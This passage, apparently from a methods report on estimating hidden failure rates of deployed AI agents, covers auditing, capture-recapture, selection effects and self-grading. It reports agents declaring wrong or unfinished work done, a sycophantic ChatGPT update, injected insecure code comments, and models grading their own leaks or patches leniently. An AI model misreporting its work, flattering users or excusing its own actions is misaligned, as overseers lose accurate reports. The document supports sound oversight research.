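Wu later added a language model that reviewed the previous day's output for signs of trouble. It found real failures, including a fabrication, but it also had silent faults of its own. Its file path was wrong at first, and a flaw in how it sampled the output led it to report that a complete text had been cut off.

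### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Wu's study doesn't count the jobs that went well, so a rate can't be calculated from it. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured a rate in an experiment. They gave four models 13 written specifications for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The agent wrote code to build each part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and a separate program measured the result exactly. A silent failure was a valid solid that the agent declared finished but that broke at least one requirement.

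Each model tried each task three times under each of three arrangements, for 156 attempts per arrangement. In the first, the agent wrote the code once and saw no measurements. In the second, it could revise the code, and the test program accepted its claim to be finished only after the agent had seen measurements of its final version. In the third, one model acted as planner, coder and checker, and the checker saw the measurements before approving the part.

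| Arrangement | Valid parts declared finished | Silently wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 120 | 22 | 18.3% |
| Agent must see measurements first | 126 | 5 | 4.0% |
| Checker must see measurements first | 89 | 4 | 4.5% |

The agent still had to compare the measurements with the specification, because they included neither the targets nor a verdict. The checker had a low error rate, but it approved far fewer parts and held back 11 that were correct.

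When an agent claims to have finished seems to matter as much as the measurements it receives. In another 156 attempts, agents received the same measurements but could declare a part finished after changing the code and before seeing the effect. They produced 14 silent failures instead of 5. That difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and half of these attempts took place three months after the ones they were compared with. But the share of completion claims that were correct also fell, from 96% to 68%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

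Measurements don't help if the agent ignores them. One agent made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole 15 millimetres deep instead of the required 30. In its final message, the agent noted that the hole was half the required length but still declared the part done.

The exact percentages won't apply to other work, because there were only 13 tasks and one of them, an L-shaped bracket whose specification could be read two ways, produced 13 of the 31 silent failures. Without the bracket, the counts are 16, 2 and 0 of 144 attempts, so measuring first still has an advantage. Rodrigues and colleagues' own measuring program also missed failures at first. When they made its checks stricter, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail, which exposed 17 more silent failures.

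An office could adopt the same rule by making its agent open the attachment and look for a signature before confirming that a signed contract is on its way, which would have stopped the Hall email.

Other runs fail because the agent never takes a necessary action, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, so a reviewer who searches the log for a wrong action won't find one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. In only 66 of them (11%) could they identify an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early and ended with a fluent message.

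### Declines that users noticed first

Large AI developers also miss silent failures, even though they have far more data than an office. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September of that year to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users received worse answers but no error messages. They began to complain in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month.

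Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The measured extent of the problem also depends on whether one counts requests or users. Even at its worst, the bug affected a minority of requests, but about 30% of the people who used the programming agent Claude Code during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

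Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, in which three separate changes made the product worse. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, so even tests of the public version didn't catch it. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, caused no visible problem in weeks of testing. After the complaints, a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one test.

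*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation at OpenAI after users reported that its programming agent, Codex, was getting worse. Neither the team's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a decline. The team found several small faults but no single large one, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. A better feedback command helped by letting engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

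Users can also approve of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user tests and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Thumbs-up ratings couldn't expose this failure, because users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up.

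We can't tell from these cases how often users notice a decline first, because a company has little reason to publish a postmortem about a problem it fixed before anyone complained. Complaints can also rise when the system hasn't changed, because people have become harder to please. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

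So a burst of complaints is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the failure rate. Asking a fixed set of questions every day with the same settings can help distinguish a worse system from stricter users. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions each day. The tracker showed no change up to October 23, 2026, the day before someone asked in a widely read post whether the model had become dumber. This doesn't rule out a decline, because the tracker had no result yet for the day of the post. It also runs the model at a fixed effort level, so it would miss a change to the default effort, which was one of the three causes in the spring.

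### Auditing runs marked as successes

The most direct remedy is to properly review a random sample of the runs that the log shows as successes. The office agent has 992 such runs in a month. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of them and finds 6 failures. The estimated failure rate is then 3%, or about 30 of the 992 runs. Because the sample contains only 6 failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 64 failures. If the reviewer had found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5%, or about 15 failures.

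As the Hall run showed, reading the log isn't enough. The reviewer also needs to open the attachment, compare it with the request, and look for a reply from the customer.

A monitor that ranks runs by how suspicious they look can make the audit more efficient. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that compares the model's internal activity with its activity in known successes. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one more suspicious 79% of the time, but only 62% of the time when no tool had returned an error. A language model acting as judge did no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose runs for human review, because most of its alarms are false when failures are rare. If a monitor caught half of the office's 30 hidden failures and flagged 10% of the good runs, only 15 of its 111 alarms would be real.

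Reviewing only the suspicious runs gives no information about the rest, so it is better to sample both groups and weight the results. For example, a reviewer could check 100 of the 200 most suspicious runs and 100 of the other 792. If they find 10 failures in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 7.92, or about 28 failures. The estimate is rough because the one failure in the second group accounts for more than a quarter of the total.

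### Comparing the log with the outside state

A script can do some of this checking on every run by comparing what the agent reported with what exists afterward in the mailbox, database or folder. The office could write one that opens each outgoing contract and looks for a signature. The script should fetch the file itself rather than rely on the agent's description of it.

Simple counts also catch many silent failures. After their own silent failures, Jayaram and colleagues recommend checking that each task makes a minimum number of model calls and that the agent's memory grows. Either check would have exposed a problem at IBM within a few runs. To find jobs that never start, Wu compares the list of jobs that should exist with the schedule on the live computer.

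Wu's incidents suggest several precautions for such checks:

- Record "access denied" separately from "nothing found", because the two can look identical in a log.
- Send alarms by a route that doesn't depend on the system under observation. During one nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, three separate alarms failed to reach anyone.
- Let the check read but not repair. One of Wu's audits also corrected the job schedule, and a bug in it created the same duplicate entry three times.

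These checks take little effort to run once written, but each one covers a problem that somebody anticipated. The random audit is still needed to find the rest.

### Planting faults to test the detectors

If a detector never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the detector may be broken. To find out which, the operator makes a copy of the system, plants a fault that the detector should catch, confirms that the alarm reaches a person, and then removes the fault. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, when a newly written check failed to react to a planted fault. Other planted faults exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

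Wu also ran a larger exercise with 16 planted faults, of which 10 repeated known incidents and 6 tested suspected weak spots. The system eventually caught all 16, but only after the first round had led to new checks. The final score therefore shows that the alarms work for those 16 faults, but doesn't estimate how many unfamiliar failures the system would catch.

An operator who plants enough faults can estimate what share of failures a detector misses. Suppose the office swaps the attachments in 40 test runs and its signature script catches 32 of them, or 80%. If the script also finds 24 real failures in a month, the estimated total is 24/0.8, or 30. The planted runs have to stay out of the failure count, and no real customer should receive one. The estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones. They're usually harder, because the person who plants a fault knows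 what the detector looks for, so the true total is probably higher.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

When two channels find failures separately, you can use the overlap between them to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an audit finds 40 failures, user reports reveal 30, and 12 failures appear on both lists. Users reported 12 of the 40 failures that the audit found, or 30%. If they report 30% of all failures, then their 30 reports imply a total of 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

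N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap of 12 is small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true. Users and auditors can both easily spot an email sent to the wrong person, but both can miss an outdated price in a long contract. When the two lists contain the same kinds of failure, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

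In the extreme case, neither channel can detect some of the failures. Suppose there are 50 of these, in addition to the 100 that users or auditors could have noticed. The audit still finds 40, users still report 30, and 12 appear in both lists, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 150, and 92 failures are unseen instead of 42. If the channels had been independent across all 150, the expected overlap would have been 8, which gives the correct estimate of 150. The extra 50 failures can't be inferred from the two lists, and the interval from 65 to 129 doesn't account for them.

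How the operator runs the audit can also distort the overlap. If auditors see the user reports first, they will find the reported failures more easily, and the estimate will be too low. If the operator reclassifies reported runs as failures and audits only the remaining successes, the overlap will be close to zero and the estimate will be far too high. For this calculation, the auditors should therefore sample from all runs, without knowing which ones users have reported.

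A third channel with different blind spots can help test the estimate of 100 failures. Suppose the signature script finds 20 failures. If the total were 100, about 12 of those 20 should already be among the 58 known ones. If only 6 are, treating the 58 and the 20 as two separate lists gives an estimated total of 58 × 20 / 6, or about 193. This figure could be too high, because the script looks for the kind of failure that people overlook. But the script has added 14 confirmed failures, so the operator can report 72 as a minimum and give both 100 and 193 as rough estimates of the total.

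## Correcting for which tasks and runs enter the record

Once an operator has found the silent failures, the log gives a fair estimate of how often the agent failed on the logged runs. The office may want a broader estimate, such as how often the agent would fail if it did all of the office's document work unattended, but the log is a poor sample of that work. The log counts a job correctly only if someone gives the job to the agent, the agent accepts it, nobody takes it over, the run finishes, its record survives and someone learns the outcome.

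The table shows the effect of these six filters on an invented month of jobs at the office. The third column gives the number of jobs the agent would get wrong if it did them alone.

| Filter | Jobs left | Failures left | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all document jobs in the office) | 1,500 | 150 | 10.0% |
| An employee gives the job to the agent | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% |
| The agent accepts it | 1,100 | 65 | 5.9% |
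| Nobody takes it over | 1,050 | 45 | 4.3% |
| The run finishes | 1,010 | 38 | 3.8% |
| The log survives | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| The log shows the failure | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

The 3.6% is the lived failure rate from the earlier example, and it correctly describes the unassisted runs that the office now lets the agent finish. It would badly mislead an office that planned to give the agent every job. In a real office, nobody knows how the agent would have done on the jobs that dropped out, so the operator has to work out whether each filter raises or lowers the rate. Most filters usually lower it, but there are exceptions.

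### Jobs the agent never receives

People choose what to give an AI system, and their choices can distort even a careful experiment. METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR considers its estimate of the time saved a likely lower bound.

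In an office, employees usually stop giving the agent the jobs it does badly, which lowers its failure rate even though the agent hasn't changed. But an employee who can send a routine contract in ten seconds may give the agent only the awkward jobs, which raises the rate. To find out which effect is larger, the operator can compare the jobs the agent received with a full list of the office's work, such as the folder of sent mail, and ask employees which jobs they do themselves.

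*RealSWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, compares the tasks it selected with those it excluded. It kept the 381 of 1,229 tasks that contained all the required information, and found that these were no easier, no smaller and no more concentrated in a few projects than the other 848. This is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in ways that were not measured. A more reliable method is to give the agent a random sample of all jobs, including ones that employees would have kept for themselves, and have a person check each result before it leaves the office.

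The mix of work also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A failure rate from October therefore covers a different mix of jobs from one in April, even if the software is the same.

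The success rate can also fall when many novices join in one month, even if the agent hasn't changed. In the same study, sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. "Verified" meant that Claude judged the session a success and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, so the gap doesn't come only from experts choosing different tasks.

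The agent's own rules filter the work again. Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics* explains that the dashboard for Fin, the company's customer service agent, separates out conversations in which escalation guidance or a preset workflow constrained the agent. Such rules tend to send risky or difficult cases to people, so they lower the failure rate on what remains. A rule that turns away a whole topic, such as anything involving a payment, may also remove easy cases and raise the rate. The operator should log every request that a rule stops, then run a sample of them in a copy of the system to see what the agent would have done.

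### When a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* reports that most agents in real organisations don't work alone for long. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. They received 306 valid replies and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in use or in a pilot. All 47 questions were optional. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five.

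The teams also used their agents where failure does little harm. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything itself. Others work in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, until their output passes a set of checks. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a fixed workflow, and 52% of the surveyed systems mainly served the organisation's own employees, who can spot a mistake before a customer does.

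These are sensible precautions, but they make it hard to infer from a good record how reliable the agent would be in wider use. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. If a person checks the work every ten steps, about 95% of the ten-step stretches contain no mistakes. An unchecked run of 100 steps has only a 61% chance of containing none. We also can't learn from the short runs what the agent does after an early mistake that nobody corrects.

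The consequences of an error also depend on the agent's permissions. A wrong diagnosis in a report wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, and the engineer may not bother to mark it as a failure. The same diagnosis could cause an outage if the agent had permission to change the live system.

Pan and colleagues' study has its own selection effects. They set out to study successful deployments, so agents that a company tried and gave up on are missing. They found their first interviewees through their professional network, and company policy determined who could talk to them. They present their findings as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

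The recorded failure rate depends on how the operator counts jobs that people took over from the agent. In the invented month, people took over 50 of the 1,100 accepted jobs, and the agent would have failed 20 of those. Counting all 50 as successes gives a failure rate of 4.1%, and counting them all as failures gives 8.6%. The correct rate for the agent alone is 5.9%. To estimate it, the operator can sample the interventions, restore a copy of the system to the moment before each one, and let the agent carry on.

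Records of real programming work suggest that people often rescue agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its output in about half of all turns.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same collection. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In about 90% of these, the only harm was lost effort and trust. In 91% of the cases that visibly ended in a solution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer complained. The low rate of lasting damage therefore depends on both the agent and an attentive developer, and it may rise if the developer stops watching.

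People can also accept more output when they check it less closely. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, but 56% in sessions where the user and agent shared the work. Yet the code from the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. The two groups may have had different kinds of work, so this doesn't prove that users checked carelessly, but it is a good reason not to use acceptance as a substitute for success.

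### What Anthropic's longer turns measure

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, shows how closely a usage record mixes the agent's ability with its users' habits. It draws on Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The API traffic covers thousands of customers, but the company can see only individual tool calls and can't reliably join them into sessions. Anthropic also can't tell whether a person reviews the result later or whether an apparent financial trade is real. Claude Code provides whole sessions, but from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

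Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

The growth does not show that the agent can do nearly twice as much alone. If ability were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each new model release, but it rose smoothly. Users may have set harder tasks or become more patient. A more capable model can even shorten turns by doing the same work faster. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to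 more tightly defined work. A long turn can also be unsuccessful, since an agent can spend 45 minutes on the wrong approach.

Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

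Part of the difference may come from which users stay. People who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the most experienced users probably include many for whom it works well. To separate this effect from growing trust, an analyst would need to follow the same people from their first session and compare those who stayed with those who left.

These habits affect any failure rate calculated from the same logs. If a beginner refuses permission for a bad command, the log contains a refusal and no damage. An experienced user with automatic approval might stop the same command halfway or notice the damage afterward. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but the record differs. Failure rates should therefore be calculated separately for runs with and without automatic approval, preferably within the same kind of task.

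### Runs that stop early and logs that go missing

Leaving out abandoned runs usually lowers the failure rate, as the earlier example showed. In its study of expertise, Anthropic looked at sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, and counted those that failed without producing any code as abandoned. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. Dropping abandoned sessions would hide failures among novices in particular.

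Counting abandoned runs as successes can overstate reliability. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* defines a "soft" resolution as one in which the customer leaves the conversation without asking for more help. That includes customers who gave up, so the operator should check what happened next. If the customer phoned the next day with the same problem, or an employee sent the file by hand ten minutes later, the run probably failed.

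Baumann and colleagues calculated how much missing sessions could matter. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2. They don't know the real share, but an operator can use the same calculation to see how large the missing share must be to overturn a conclusion.

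A fixed reporting period can also exclude long runs. If an operator counts only runs that both began and ended in March, a week-long job is less likely to be included than a one-minute job. Long jobs have more steps in which to fail, so excluding them usually lowers the measured failure rate. The operator can avoid this by waiting for every run that started in March to end, then counting them all.

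A finished run may still leave no log. A crash can destroy the record of the failure that caused it, which lowers the recorded failure rate. The easiest test is to compare the log with an independent count, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 1,010 runs and the log contains 1,000, the operator knows that 10 are missing and can look into why.

Voluntary logging has a less predictable effect. Tang and colleagues warn that the developers in their data chose to make their sessions public, so early adopters are overrepresented and private company projects underrepresented. Early adopters may be better at using agents, but they may also give them harder tasks. A company could check for this bias by asking its less enthusiastic employees to log their sessions for a week.

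Privacy rules and research choices also remove tasks and runs from the record. Anthropic's autonomy study drops groups of actions that too few customers perform, so it can't show how well agents do rare work. A later Anthropic study leaves out Claude Code runs without a live user, which the study describes as a substantial share of activity. OpenAI's forecasts of undesired behaviour also exclude some traffic.

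Even a random sample can be skewed if it is drawn from the wrong unit. Anthropic drew its API sample from individual tool calls, so a programming job with 200 calls was 200 times as likely to appear as a job with one call. The sample therefore suits questions about tool calls but not questions about jobs.

Some collections of real work are deliberately selective. *Trace2Eval* (2026) began with about 20,000 sessions of programming agents, kept the 14,603 that involved code, and drew 300 candidates in proportion to the mix of users' requests. Later screening favoured tasks hard enough to reveal differences between agents. The result is a better test, but an agent's failure rate on it will probably be higher than in the original traffic.

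### Outcomes known only for chosen cases

Statisticians call the last filter the selective labels problem. Outcomes are known only for cases that somebody chose to act on or check. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. We learn whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if the judge releases them. If a program would have released someone whom the judge kept in jail, we can't check whether that person would have appeared.

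*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in work on small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, repayment records showed which was right only if the officer had approved the loan. If the officer had refused it, there was no loan to repay.

Missing outcomes still leave a range of possible answers. Suppose software would approve 600 applications. Loan officers approved 500 of these and refused the other 100, and 25 of the approved borrowers defaulted. The software's default rate could be anywhere from 4.2% (25 in 600), if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, to 20.8% (125 in 600), if all 100 would have defaulted. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, because its width depends on how often the officers refuse applicants whom the software would accept.

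D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial. Chance determines which of the officers' decisions include advice from the software, so both groups of applicants contain, on average, the same number of people who would default. If officers approve more defaulters in one group, they must have refused fewer, so we can compare the two ways of deciding without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid. This assumes that a borrower's repayment doesn't depend on who made the decision. For software acting alone, the trial gives only a range, but a narrower one than records from a single way of deciding would give.

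Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a 2018 paper, argues that they often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if officers always refuse applicants without a bank account, the records contain no approved applicants without one to represent those who were refused.

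The problem is easier when an office agent has completed a run that nobody has checked, because somebody still can. Suppose employees check 400 of 1,000 runs and find 20 failures. The failure rate among checked runs is 5%, but the overall rate may differ because employees tend to check runs that look wrong. Without information about the other 600, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. Auditing a random sample of the unchecked runs, like the earlier audit of runs marked as successes, narrows that range. Jobs that a person took over are more like the refused loans, because the agent never finished them.

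Sometimes the operator learns the outcome of a run late. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent for medical insurance approvals and learns of its mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. A failure rate calculated at the end of the month will miss most of these mistakes. The operator should give every run the same waiting period, say 90 days, before counting it.

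In other cases the outcome never reaches the log. About 91% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied have no visible resolution. Developers also fix some mistakes without comment, particularly small coding errors, but they tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. A count of complaints therefore overstates how common ignored instructions are relative to coding errors.

### Operational profiles

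To predict how reliable an agent will be, the operator has to specify what work it will do. Software engineers do this with an operational profile, which Musa (1999) defines as the complete set of a system's functions with the probability of each. In Musa's example of a telephone service, 18% of operations are answered voice calls to customers without a pager, 17% are unanswered calls to such customers, and 15% are faxes. The profile should also include work that customers never notice. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* lists auditing part of the phone number database as an operation of the same service.

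Testers then choose test cases in these proportions, so that the share of failed tests estimates the failure rate in use. A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability, so this approach is useful even though most tests repeat ordinary operations that work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

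Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their definition of reliability uses an operational profile as the stated conditions. In their evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, or about 59% if the proportions were reversed. Zhao therefore argues that reliability has to refer to particular users and conditions.

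An operator can estimate the profile from the log, but the log contains only the tasks and runs that passed the filters. For a claim about all the office's document work, the shares should come from the full list of 1,500 jobs. Recent requests, including those the agent turned away, are a better source for a claim about next month's requests.

### Reweighting a failure rate

If the log records what kind of task each run was, the operator can adjust the failure rate to a different mix. Suppose a log contains 9,000 easy tasks, of which 18 failed (0.2%), and 1,000 hard tasks, of which 50 failed (5%). The overall rate is 68 in 10,000, or 0.68%. Another office has the same two kinds of task in equal numbers. To predict its failure rate, multiply the rate for each kind by its share of the new work and add the results:

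0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.6%

The chance of getting through a day of 20 tasks without a failure falls from 87% to 59%, although the agent is the same.

The new estimate is also less certain, because half of the prediction now depends on only 1,000 hard tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 0.8% for the original rate and from about 1.9% to 3.3% for the reweighted one. If the log had contained 20 hard tasks with one failure among them, the rate for hard tasks would still be 5%, but the interval for the prediction would run from about 0.2% to 12.5%.

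An operator who expects more hard tasks should therefore test more of them than the log contains. Zhao notes that testers can deliberately oversample failure-prone cases and then reweight the results to match real use. If the operator is unsure what share of the work will be hard, it can publish a range of predicted failure rates. For example, if hard tasks will make up between 30% and 60% of the work, the predicted failure rate ranges from 1.6% to 3.1%.

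Reweighting is just as useful for comparing two periods. Suppose that in the next month the office sends the agent 9,600 easy tasks, of which 24 fail, and 400 hard ones, of which 24 also fail. The failure rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.25% on easy tasks and from 5% to 6% on hard ones, but the overall rate has dropped from 0.68% to 0.48% because employees sent fewer hard tasks. With the first month's mix of tasks, the new overall rate would be 0.83%.

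### When reweighting fails

Weighting the logged runs cannot correct for a kind of task that the log doesn't contain. If 10% of the new office's work consists of contracts in a language the agent has never handled, the log can't be used to estimate the failure rate on those contracts. Even if the failure rate on the other 90% is 0.68%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 10.6%, and collecting more English contracts would not narrow that range.

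Differences in difficulty that the log doesn't record are harder to notice, because the log appears to contain the right kind of task. The 1,000 hard tasks in the log may be the less difficult ones, which employees were willing to hand over. Suppose the new office has 5,000 hard tasks, and only 1,000 resemble those in the log. The other 4,000 are the kind that employees used to keep for themselves, and the agent fails 15% of them. Including the 5,000 easy tasks, the agent fails 660 of 10,000 tasks, or 6.6%, instead of the predicted 2.6%.

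Wording can also make a task harder in ways that the task categories don't show. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. Later models may be less sensitive to format, but two offices can still send the same request in forms that the agent handles differently. Recording document length, language, the number of files and the user's experience makes the categories more useful, but it won't capture every reason a job is hard.

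Reweighting also assumes that people will keep supervising the agent as before. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake on 10% of hard tasks and employees catch half of these, which produces the 5% in the log. As their trust grows, they switch on automatic approval and catch only a fifth of the mistakes. The failure rate on hard tasks rises to 8%, and the prediction for the evenly mixed office rises from 2.6% to 4.1%. If trust also leads them to hand over harder jobs, the mix of tasks and the failure rates both change.

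To test the prediction, the new office could give the agent 200 randomly chosen jobs from its whole workload, under the supervision it plans to use, and have a reviewer check every result. The office should expect about 5 failures if the 2.6% failure rate is right, and about 13 if the jobs employees used to keep for themselves are as hard as in the example above.

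## Checking a grader that belongs to the system it grades

A reviewer can check 200 jobs by hand, but not a log the size of Anthropic's. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents in August 2026. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 1,400 people a working year. One automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

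In a log of this size, a model gives nearly every verdict, and the same company often developed both that model and the agent. OpenAI uses its own models as graders. The operator needs to know how often the grader is wrong, and whether it tends to be wrong on the same runs where the agent is wrong.

### How a grader comes to share the agent's errors

If the office agent and its grader run on the same model, they learned from the same text and probably have the same gaps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result. The paper also warns that when developers optimise an agent against human review, the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. The same should apply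 to a model grader that helped train the agent.

A grader from another developer avoids some of this overlap, but if it reads only the transcript, it lacks the same information the agent lacked and would still miss the Hall failure. The office can also introduce a mistaken premise. If it tells both models that files marked "final" are signed, both will accept the draft, whichever companies built them. Jarmak therefore treats graders from different model families as a precaution whose effect the operator has to measure.

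### How models rate their own work

A grader may also be lenient towards work that it recognises as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all older than today's leading models. Each model rated the same piece of work in different positions in a conversation, so the work's quality can't explain a change in the rating. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it within a single answer.

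In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models write fixes for real programming problems that a weaker model had failed to solve and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated correct fixes from incorrect ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one answer. In the last two cases, ratings rose more for incorrect fixes than for correct ones.

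In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to do something insecure, and kept only the cases where it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when the patch appeared as its own work. A third experiment used a simulated email account with confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

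Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its rating. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Ratings shifted much more when the work appeared in the model's own turn, and most when the model had written it. Longer reasoning before the rating didn't reliably help.

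An operator who tests a grader on a fixed set of examples can miss this problem. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on code from another model, even when the code appeared in Claude's own turn. The operator would conclude that the format was harmless, then use it on the agent's own work, where the grader performs worse.

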